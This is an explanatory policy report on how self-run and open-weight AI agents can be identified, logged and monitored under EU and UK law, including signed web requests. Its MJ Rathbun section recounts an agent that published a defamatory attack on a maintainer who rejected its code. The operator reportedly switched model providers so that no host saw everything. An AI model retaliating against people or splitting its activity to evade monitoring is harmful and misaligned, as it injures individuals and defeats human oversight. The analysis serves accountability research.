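# Regulating the identification and monitoring of self-run and open-weight AI agents

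## What a self-run agent is and what others can see of it

An AI agent is a computer system, usually a language model with tools and a memory, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. People use agents to answer email, book travel and write software. Many agents run on the servers of a company that provides them as a service, and that company can label what an agent does, keep a record of it and shut the agent down. Self-run agents have no such provider. A person or firm starts the agent on a computer they choose, often with a model that anyone can download, and it can run without anyone else knowing it exists.

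Researchers and lawmakers have proposed that agents carry some form of identification and that somebody log or monitor what they do. The hosting company is the obvious party to carry these duties for a hosted agent. A self-run agent, which its user starts and controls directly, has no such obvious party, and any duty has to fall on someone who can see at least part of the agent's activity. Who that is depends on which parts make up the agent and where they run.

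### The model and the software around it

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less a human intervenes or specifies how to reach them. A language model alone has little agency because it only receives and returns text. It becomes the core of an agent when another program calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions its replies propose, and feeds the results into the next call. Researchers often call that program scaffolding; a plainer name is agent software. It also supplies tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a memory that lasts between sessions.

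The definition of an "open agentic system" in *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two further features. Such a system acts with real privileges on a computer, so it can delete files or send messages under its user's authority, and outside developers can extend it with new tools. The paper's running example is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger.

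OpenClaw comes without a model of its own. FitzGerald (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that its central software, the Gateway, runs on the user's device, where it manages connections to email, calendar and other services and stores the agent's memory. To book a restaurant, the Gateway might look up free evenings and dietary preferences and send them to the user's chosen model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or the open model DeepSeek. The user can switch models with a one-line command without losing the memory or connections. Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have launched equivalents, and Nvidia has built an open-source version with extra security tools on the same framework.

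FitzGerald focuses on competition, since users do not have to get their agent from the company that makes the model. The same design also divides control, because neither the model's developer nor the agent software's developer runs the agent. Only the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, can always change or stop it.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes releases in which the developer makes the weights public, so that anyone can download the model, run it and build on it. The developer then cannot see what people do with their copies. People can run a copy with a program such as llama.cpp, which Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, used on a laptop. The program needs no internet connection or account, and it answers requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service. Agent software that can call a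 model over the internet in that format can therefore also call a local one.

### Five arrangements

In the arrangement most familiar to the public, a platform hosts the finished agent, and customers give it tasks through a website or an app. An operator can instead run the agent software and have it call a model on a model host's servers, as when someone connects OpenClaw to Claude. The operator can also run an open-weight model, either on a rented cloud server or on their own machine. One agent can use several models, some hosted and some local, and switch among them as it works.

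In all these arrangements, the agent acts on services such as websites, banks and code repositories. The table shows what each party could see if it looked.

| Arrangement | Platform | Model host | Cloud provider | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's agent | Instructions, model inputs and outputs, tool calls, the customer's account | Often the platform itself; otherwise the prompts that the platform sends | The platform's account and computing load, seldom the individual user | Requests that reach it, with any identifier the platform attaches |
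| Own agent software, hosted model | None exists | Every prompt and reply, and the paying account; not what the software does between calls | Nothing if the software runs on the operator's machine; otherwise the customer's account and traffic | Requests that reach it |
| Open weights on a rented server | None exists | None exists | The customer's account, the size and hours of the rental, network traffic; the content only by inspecting the machine | Requests that reach it |
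| Open weights on one's own machine | None exists | None exists | None involved | Requests that reach it |
| A mix of several models | None exists | Each host sees only the prompts that come to it | Varies with which parts run on rented machines | Requests that reach it, usually with no sign of which model lay behind them |

A model host can see the information an agent works from, because the agent software has to send the model whatever it needs for the next step. That can include the web page the agent has just opened or the email it is about to answer. The host also sees the action the model proposes in response, but it learns whether the software carried out that action, and with what result, only if a later prompt contains the outcome.

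Cloud providers see less of the content and more of the scale. Chan and colleagues point out that a very large deployment of agents uses enough computing power to attract notice, while a single agent on a small rented server looks much like any other customer's program. The services' column hardly changes from row to row. Every agent that acts on the outside world has to send a request somewhere, even when its model runs on its operator's own hardware, but each service sees only the requests it receives. An agent can also use a website's ordinary pages as a human visitor would, in which case the service may not know it is dealing with an agent.

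### Three measures that start from a host

Most of the policy discussion uses three categories that Chan and colleagues set out. An agent identifier indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, in some versions, which one. It might be a watermark in an image or an extra line in the header of a web request. Its designers have to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can read it and how narrowly it points to a particular agent. They can also attach what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, with information about the underlying model, the tools and permissions of this particular agent, and the people or companies behind it. (Cryptographic signatures can make such information harder to fake.)

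Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens in order to flag or block it. Because agents act quickly, the checks have to be largely automatic, and they work best for clear rules such as spending caps or limits on which tools an agent may use. Monitoring need not store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that deletes a harmful message immediately, without keeping the chat history. A mild response could be for the host to pause the agent until its user confirms an unusual action.

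Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened and whose choices led to it. They also help with harms that are too slow or too spread out for a live check to catch, which may require keeping them long after the agent has stopped. A host's log shows how the agent behaved overall, while a service's log is better evidence of what the agent did to that service.

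All three begin with a company that serves the agent, or the model inside it, to users. Chan and colleagues call this company the deployer, though the EU's AI Act uses that word for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. They start with the company because it already handles the inputs and outputs, so it can add an identifier, run checks or save a log without asking anyone else for access. They also judged that such companies probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, since the most capable models were available only through them and using such a company's service is easier than running a system oneself.

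One of their examples shows why this starting point matters. A regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier in the transactions to an agent card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. If the agent is self-run, the regulator can find the card, if there is one, but then has only the operator to ask. Logs also depend on the operator. According to FitzGerald, OpenClaw produces them automatically but keeps them on the user's device in readable files that the user can edit or delete. They can help an operator find out what went wrong, but they are poor evidence against an uncooperative one.

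Chan and colleagues devote a separate part of their paper to agents that bypass hosting companies, and look to cloud providers and services for help with them. They also describe a user who combines systems from different companies into one agent, so that no single part seems significant enough to justify any measures. They warn that a malicious actor could do this deliberately to avoid detection.

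### How capable open-weight models are

How much the gap matters depends partly on how good a model one can run without a host. The best models are still available only through their makers, but open-weight models are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag using a common index of test scores. He counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open-weight model with that score became public. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi was 93 days behind an earlier Claude model that had reached its level, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

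Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds a similar lag, averaging four months since January 2026. Neither figure includes models that laboratories have not released, so the lag behind the best existing systems is probably longer. But public models are the relevant comparison for rules that rely on model hosts, because those are the models an operator gives up by no longer using the hosts. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was already 71 days behind by Raschka's measure.

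Capabilities that are months old can still be serious. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for six releases.

The largest open-weight models do not fit on ordinary computers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and most people who want to run a model that size will have to rent hardware from a cloud provider. But Epoch AI found that a single top-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run smaller models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and it cautions that the lag may be longer in real use because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

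In November 2026, Lasn ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory. All three passed 13 or 14 of 14 checks on calling tools correctly, the basic skill an agent needs. He tested only the smallest in an agent loop, where it passed three of six checks, or five when it could write private notes before answering. Six checks on one machine are thin evidence, but they suggest that a home computer can run a usable agent, though not yet a very reliable one.

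### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The change replaced one numerical function with a faster equivalent in three places. The account reported that this cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal because the account's website described it as an OpenClaw agent and the task was for human contributors.

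Shambaugh had reasons beyond dislike of AI. The programmer Willison (2026), who wrote about the episode that week, noted that the task was labelled "Good first issue". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that the maintainers keep such tasks for beginners, and that Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than the change itself would have taken him. Matplotlib also requires a human in the loop for new code. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too machine-dependent to be worth having anyway.

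The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, then published an attack of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), another post on its blog, describes how the agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote an article accusing him of hypocrisy and "gatekeeping", published it online, and linked to it from the closed proposal. The post includes "Research is weaponizable" in its list of lessons. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

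Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh used a method that Robert Lehmann had sent him to compile a record of the account's public activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The record shows that no human was doing the typing but, as Shambaugh accepts, it doesn't rule out a human who sent one instruction at the right moment.

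About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in part, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. OpenClaw ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the operator's personal data, and had its own accounts. The operator switched among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator supervised the agent through messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I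 apologize."

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw keeps a plain-English description of an agent's character. The agent can rewrite this file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

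Almost everything in the last two paragraphs rests on the operator's word. The public record establishes the proposal, the attack, the link and the timing. Whoever wrote the operator's statement also fairly clearly had access to the agent's blog, because the statement appeared there. No independent evidence supports the claims about the virtual machine and the rotation of models, or the operator's claims not to have ordered the attack or read the article before it went up. The agent had posted a SOUL.md that matches the operator's except for several missing lines at the end, but someone with access to the blog could have written both. The operator's denial, as posted, contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the context calls for "did not". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed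 or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

If the account is true, the set-up was close to the combination of systems that Chan and colleagues had described two years earlier. Each model host would have received some of the prompts, and perhaps none that looked alarming on its own. The operator did not say where the virtual machine ran, so a cloud provider may or may not have been involved. GitHub saw the requests that reached it but not the instructions behind them. The attack also did not require a frontier model. An open-weight model on the operator's own computer could plausibly now look up a profile, write an article and upload it, in which case no model host would have seen anything.

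Shambaugh knew from the agent's website that he was dealing with an agent, and he closed the proposal for that reason, so a label identifying it as an agent would have added nothing. He lacked a link from the agent to a person, and there is still no public link. He found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. The account has gone quiet. The entry on the case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown.

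## Who is legally responsible when no platform runs the agent

Identifying the person who ran an agent like MJ Rathbun would not establish whether that person had a legal duty to label the agent or keep records of what it did. In the European Union, that depends mainly on the AI Act, a 2024 law that the EU amended in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Act uses the method of product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and adds lighter transparency duties for some other systems. It does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this a deliberate choice, so that the law would not need a new definition whenever the technology changed. The Act covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that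 can influence a physical or virtual environment. This clearly includes agents, whoever runs them. But the Act assigns duties by role, and it is often unclear who holds each role for a self-run agent.

### Providers, deployers and people at home

The two main roles are provider and deployer. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether the provider charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition leaves out anyone who does so in "a personal non-professional activity", and Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion with the stricter wording "purely personal". (The Act also uses the word "operator", as an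 umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers and several others. It does not mean the person who runs an agent.)

When a platform hosts the agent, the roles are easy to assign. The platform is the provider, a business that uses the agent is a deployer, and a private customer is neither.

Responsibility for a self-run agent is harder to determine because both exclusions cover only deployers, and providers have no equivalent. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", so someone who builds an agent and runs it at home may be its provider, with a provider's duties, even though the Act imposes no duties on that person as its user.

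Whether this reading holds depends on what counts as developing a system. The European Commission's help desk for the Act says that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model, and that it is an AI system because it will usually have some form of interface (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). On that view, a file of weights is not yet a system, and arguably neither is OpenClaw, which comes without a model. The system comes into existence when the operator combines the two, so the operator is the natural candidate for its developer.

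The text of the law also supports the opposite reading, that a hobbyist is not a manufacturer, and there are good arguments for it. Installing two finished programs and writing a page of instructions involves little development, and a hobbyist seldom puts anything into service under a name or trademark. It would also be odd for lawmakers to exempt people at home as users but regulate them as manufacturers.

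### The open-source exemption

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under Article 5 (banned practices) or Article 50 (transparency duties). Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* attributes the exemption to the value of open source to research, innovation and economic growth.

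The exemption makes little difference for agents. An agent that writes to people, or generates text at all, comes under Article 50, which imposes duties and also removes the exemption. An agent that does neither and is not high-risk would have almost no duties even without the exemption. The exemption also covers only what has been released. OpenClaw's code is public, but an operator's particular combination of software, model, instructions and accounts usually is not.

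Not every downloadable model counts as open source. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* describes Commission guidelines under which a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires an additional licence above a certain number of users. Those guidelines concern the exemption for general-purpose models, which is separate from the one for AI systems. The definition of a free and open-source AI system was still uncertain when EOLE, a European event on open-source law, discussed it in 2024.

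### Disclosure and log duties in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties and left most of the transparency duties unchanged. The table shows the law as of the first week of December 2026.

| Provision | Duty | Who owes it | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
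| Article 50(1) | Design a system that interacts directly with people so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read | Provider | Yes; for systems on the market before 2 August 2026, only since 2 December |
| Article 50(4) | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
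| Article 12 | Build a high-risk system so that it records events automatically | Provider | No |
| Article 19 | Keep those logs for at least six months, as far as they are under one's control | Provider | No |
| Article 26(6) | The same | Deployer | No |

The logging duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the extra time should allow the EU's standards bodies to publish technical standards that providers can follow to comply. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also mention delays in setting up national supervision. The short grace period for marking generated content covered only older systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications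 regulator AKOS, stresses that this grace period did not cover the other transparency duties.

Article 50's general duty to reveal that an AI is involved falls on the provider, who designed the system. The person whose agent sends a message has this duty only if they are also the provider. Article 50 does not require an agent to reveal who runs it, so full compliance would not have told Shambaugh who was running the agent.

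The Commission has given little guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 its AI Office had published nothing specific to agents or autonomous tool use, and that the help desk called its own answer "only preliminary". In May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes a companion draft on Article 50.

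Gardhouse and colleagues think the classification draft brings much-needed clarity on systems that can serve many purposes. Under the draft, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. This could affect companies that sell agent software with the promise that it can do anything. The draft is less helpful for agents that people assemble for their own use, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the information its provider supplies, and people who build for themselves usually write no instructions or terms of service.

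### Four cases

A hobbyist in Lyon might connect OpenClaw to an open-weight model on a home computer and let it post comments and articles under an invented name. The hobbyist earns nothing from it, so the activity is non-professional and the hobbyist is probably not a deployer under the AI Act. But the exemption also requires the activity to be "personal", and a court might find that it isn't. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a similar exemption in data-protection law, for household activity, does not cover publishing to the whole internet. Even as a deployer, the hobbyist would owe disclosure only for deepfakes and for text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, which would hardly include a dispute over a rejected code change.

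If a hobbyist who builds an agent for personal use counts as a provider, the hobbyist must design it so that the people it talks to know it is an AI. The MJ Rathbun account would have mostly met this duty, since its website described it as an OpenClaw agent. Its operator called the project an experiment and might have claimed an exemption on that basis. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as testing before release, but the second exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. Contributing to a live software project looks much more like real-world testing than laboratory work.

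The other parties have few legal duties. OpenClaw mainly talks to its own user, who knows what it is. Its developers also place it on the market only if they supply it "in the course of a commercial activity". The model's developer has duties about documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks, but none that concern one person's agent. Nobody in this case has to keep a log or connect the invented name to a person.

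A freelance translator whose agent answers clients' emails, sends quotes and chases unpaid invoices is a deployer, because the use is professional. But deployers have very few duties under the Act when the system isn't high-risk. They must support AI literacy among their staff, a duty that the Omnibus softened and that has little effect on someone who works alone. They must also make the disclosures in Article 50(4), which do not cover ordinary business email.

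That leaves the provider's duty to let clients know that they are dealing with an AI. If the translator subscribes to a hosted agent, the platform has that duty. If the translator runs OpenClaw with Claude, Anthropic has supplied a model and the OpenClaw project has supplied free software, but neither has supplied this agent. Either the translator is the provider and has the duty, or nobody has it. A careful translator would add a line to the agent's emails saying that they come from an AI, rather than wait for a court to decide. If the translator reads and sends each message personally, the client is probably dealing with a human who uses a writing tool, and the duty does not apply. The Act does not require a log in either case, though data-protection law applies to the clients' details as it would for any business.

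The third case is a company that wants an agent to read job applications and rank the applicants. It downloads an open-weight model, connects it to agent software and runs both on its own server. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the open-source exemption does not apply. The company is a deployer, and almost certainly a provider as well, since it has built a system and put it into service for its own use. If the software it started from already counted as a general-purpose AI system, the company is still a provider, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider.

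Once the high-risk duties begin, the company will have to build in logging, keep the logs for at least six months, assign people to oversee the agent, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. It must keep more logs because it runs the agent itself. Both retention rules cover only logs under the party's control, and this company controls all of them, while one that rents a hosted agent may control few. The Act therefore covers this self-run agent at least as fully as it would a hosted one.

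The company may get little help from the people whose work it builds on. Under the amended Article 25(2), as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the original provider of a system must give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The original provider escapes these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An open-source developer can do this by adding a sentence to the documentation. The Act also exempts developers of open-source models from having to write documentation for those who build on them, unless the model is in the most capable class.

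In December 2026, though, the company owes none of the high-risk duties. If its agent interviews applicants by chat, they must be able to tell that it is an AI, and data-protection law limits decisions made by a machine alone. But the AI Act does not yet require a record of how the agent ranked applicants. Even after the high-risk duties begin, a transitional rule exempts private companies whose systems are already in use until the system's design changes significantly. That gives companies a reason to deploy their systems early. The exemption may not last long for an agent, since operators often change their agents' models and tools.

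In the last case, the owner has fine-tuned the agent's model, which means training it further on new examples. People do this to give a model a special skill or to stop it refusing certain requests. Under Article 25, a person who alters a system takes over the provider's responsibility only by making a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk, or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The definition of substantial modification refers to changes that the provider did not foresee in the conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system must go through. A hobbyist's agent has never had such an assessment. Article 25 adds no duty if the hobbyist from the first case fine-tunes the posting agent to be more combative, but a company that fine-tunes a hiring agent it bought from a supplier may well become its provider.

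A separate test determines who counts as the provider of the model itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Fine-tuning a model for a single agent normally uses a tiny fraction of that.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and the open-source exemption does not apply to this ban. Under the Omnibus recitals, a provider should guard against foreseeable ways around its safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". Retraining a model to remove those safeguards probably is such a modification, so the original developer may not be responsible for the result. The person who retrained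 the model could be liable as a provider, if building a system for one's own use is enough to count as one, or as a deployer, if the use is professional. For a private user who is neither, enforcement has to come from criminal law.

Agents can also change without anyone retraining them, as when an OpenClaw agent rewrites its own SOUL.md. Nannini and colleagues call such gradual change "runtime behavioral drift". They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If the agent is not high-risk, its owner does not have to trace the drift.

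### What researchers find wanting, and what can be said for the limits

Gardhouse and colleagues trace the Act's difficulties with agents to assumptions that suited earlier systems: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that providers and deployers are distinct parties with distinct knowledge. An agent, however, can acquire new tools and move between private and professional tasks. They also describe a problem of "many hands". The Act relies on providers to pass information along the chain, but a model's developer cannot foresee the risks of combining it with particular tools, and whoever combines them often knows little about the model. They argue that splitting enforcement powers between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention, and that regulators who check only occasionally lack the means to oversee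 systems that act continuously.

Most of this applies even more strongly to self-run agents. The publisher of open weights and the person who runs them may have no relationship, not even a customer account. But Gardhouse and colleagues focus on high-risk agents that run on a model in the most capable class. The hobbyist's agent and the translator's agent are not high-risk, so a reform that fixed everything Gardhouse and colleagues criticise in the high-risk rules would change little for either.

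Nannini and colleagues write for companies that know they are providers. Their main advice is to list all of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The hiring company and the translator could both do this, but the translator has little reason to look for compliance advice.

Their analysis also gives one of the better arguments for the Act as it stands. They find that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its architecture. A customer-service agent is subject to transparency duties, and the same agent becomes high-risk once it takes part in credit decisions. So a company cannot escape the hiring rules by moving its agent from a platform to its own server. A law aimed at all self-run agents would burden many harmless ones and might still miss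 a dangerous use on a platform.

The exclusion for private use is also easier to defend than the hobbyist's case suggests. Most private agents will sort email or book restaurants. A general duty to label and log them would fall on millions of people, and checking compliance would mean inspecting home computers. Such a duty would also have done little about an operator as evasive as MJ Rathbun's. Volunteers who publish agent software cannot see or stop what others do with it, and heavy duties might persuade them to stop publishing. The delay to the high-risk rules had a practical reason too, since companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards existed.

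None of these arguments applies to the translator. The use is professional, the clients are not party to the arrangement, and telling them would take one sentence. Yet it is unclear whether anyone legally has to tell them, because the Act places the disclosure duty on a system's designer, and a self-run agent may have no designer apart from its user. Extending the duty to professional deployers would remove the doubt without affecting private users or open-source developers.

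### The UK's reliance on existing law

Britain has no general statute that divides AI duties between providers and deployers. Its regulators apply the law they already enforce, and in autumn 2026 they began to explain how it applies to personal AI agents. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission (still widely known as the ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduced a joint statement on the subject on 30 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises the statement's practical advice, which is that businesses should think about how consumers will know that an agent is acting for them, how they give it permission, and who is responsible if something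 goes wrong.

On 16 November the four regulators published a letter to the Chancellor, the ministers responsible for digital policy and for business, and the Minister for AI. According to DRCF (2026), the letter was meant to update ministers on the regulators' joint work and set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), firms should approach the regulators early, meet the applicable requirements before launch, and reassess the product whenever it changes. Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, quotes the letter in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) as saying that some firms had engaged constructively, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

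The launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent, was an early example of the method. On 24 November the competition authority confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions, and the ICO confirmed that Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting as the product develops. Malcolm (2026) set out the ICO's expectations the same day in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*. Organisations that develop, deploy or integrate consumer agents must be able to show how they comply with data-protection law, and the ICO will publish guidance in spring 2027.

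In principle, this approach suits self-run agents fairly well. The Financial Conduct Authority's statement, as Legal 500 reports it, focuses on the activities an agent performs, and regulated firms keep their own obligations when they rely on someone else's agent. Nobody has to decide whether a translator "developed" a system or what its documented purpose was. The translator must handle clients' data lawfully and must not mislead them, with or without an agent. The hiring company is already subject to equality and data-protection law, whereas the EU's logging duties are a year away. The hobbyist remains answerable under defamation and harassment law for what the agent publishes, though only if someone can identify the hobbyist.

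The method used with Meta is harder to apply to self-run agents. Early talks, amended terms and voluntary monitoring all need a firm that is launching a product and cares about its standing with regulators. When someone in Leeds installs OpenClaw, there is no launch to discuss and nobody to sign a monitoring arrangement. Existing law also tends to act after harm has occurred, and it contains no general duty to log an agent's actions, though Lewis Silkin notes that some respondents to a DRCF report on consumers and AI asked for traceable logs.

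The regulators understandably concentrate on consumers and commerce, but Loosemore knows of no senior figure in government who has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. A tax office or benefits agency will receive forms from such agents whether or not it has a policy, and some of those agents will be self-run.

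## Kinds of agent identifier and what each one proves

Agent identifiers vary widely in what they prove. Some only disclose that an AI is writing, while others provide the link to a person that was missing in the MJ Rathbun case. The table lists the main kinds, starting with those that prove least.

| Identifier | Example | What a successful check establishes | Who could issue it for a self-run agent |
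|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "I am an AI agent" on a profile page | Nothing, since there is nothing to check | The operator |
| Unsigned label | An agent's name in a browser's user-agent string | Nothing, since anyone can copy it | The operator |
| Signed request | Web Bot Auth | The signer holds a key published at a certain web address | The operator, or a company that publishes keys for others |
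| Credential for a person or firm | A key registered under a verified legal name | An issuer checked who registered the key | Someone able to check identities |
| Delegation credential | A signed permission to book flights up to a spending limit | The holder of a certain account allowed the agent to do certain things | The operator, with a login provider vouching for the account |
| Proof about software | A proof that an unaltered copy of a program is running | A particular program produced the output | A chip maker, or the program itself through a mathematical proof |

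The order is only rough. A proof about software can be mathematically strong and still leave the operator anonymous.

### Statements and labels

A plain statement, such as the one on MJ Rathbun's website, is useful only if the person who wrote it is honest. An operator can omit it, and a human can pretend to be an agent.

An agent can state its name in the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends with every request to a website to identify itself. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that anyone can send the same string. An agent that drives an ordinary browser such as Chromium may also need to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

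Sites can instead look at an agent's IP address, the number that identifies its network connection. This works poorly for agents on rented servers, because the address belongs to the cloud provider and having one's own block of addresses is expensive. The IP address of a home connection can change, and several people may share it.

### A signed web request, step by step

Meunier and Major's protocol replaces the label with a signature. It comes from Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A private key produces signatures and a matching public key can only check them, so an agent can show that it holds the private key without sending it.

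Suppose a freelance translator's agent has to fetch a form from a client's invoicing site.

1. The translator's computer generates the key pair. The private key stays with the agent software.
2. The translator publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, on a website that the translator controls. The file sits at a standard path, so any site can find it.
3. For each request, the agent software composes a short text with the invoicing site's host name, the address of the key directory, the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. It signs this text and adds three headers to the request, which give the directory's address, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature itself.
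4. The invoicing site reads the address, fetches the directory and picks out the key with the right fingerprint. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. The site rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if any covered part has changed or the signature has expired.

The signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. The site can then recognise the address next time, limit its traffic or block it. Because the site identifies the translator by its address, not its key, the translator can replace an old key and still be recognised.

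Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, so it has no safeguard against an operator dropping one address and setting up another.

The draft requires the signature to cover the site's host name but not the page or the content, so anyone who captures a signed request could reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign a digest of the content. Without one, a signature on MJ Rathbun's requests would have been weak evidence that the agent had submitted any particular comment.

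### Status and adoption of Web Bot Auth

The current draft is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, intend it to become a formal standard, but the IETF has not approved it. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group aimed to submit its specifications to the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026, a date it has clearly missed.

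According to the same post, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large number of websites, already checks these signatures in its firewall and bot-management products. Programmers have also written open-source versions in several languages, but the different systems do not yet work together well. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, reports that at least one major checking system accepts only an older form of one header and rejects the form that the draft prescribes, so an agent that follows the draft exactly could fail the check. None of the systems Singh observed detects a reused signature. Most web requests still carry no signature.

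### Tying a key to a person or firm

To link a key to a person, somebody has to check who the person is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares it to car registration, where a registry links a number plate to a driver. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

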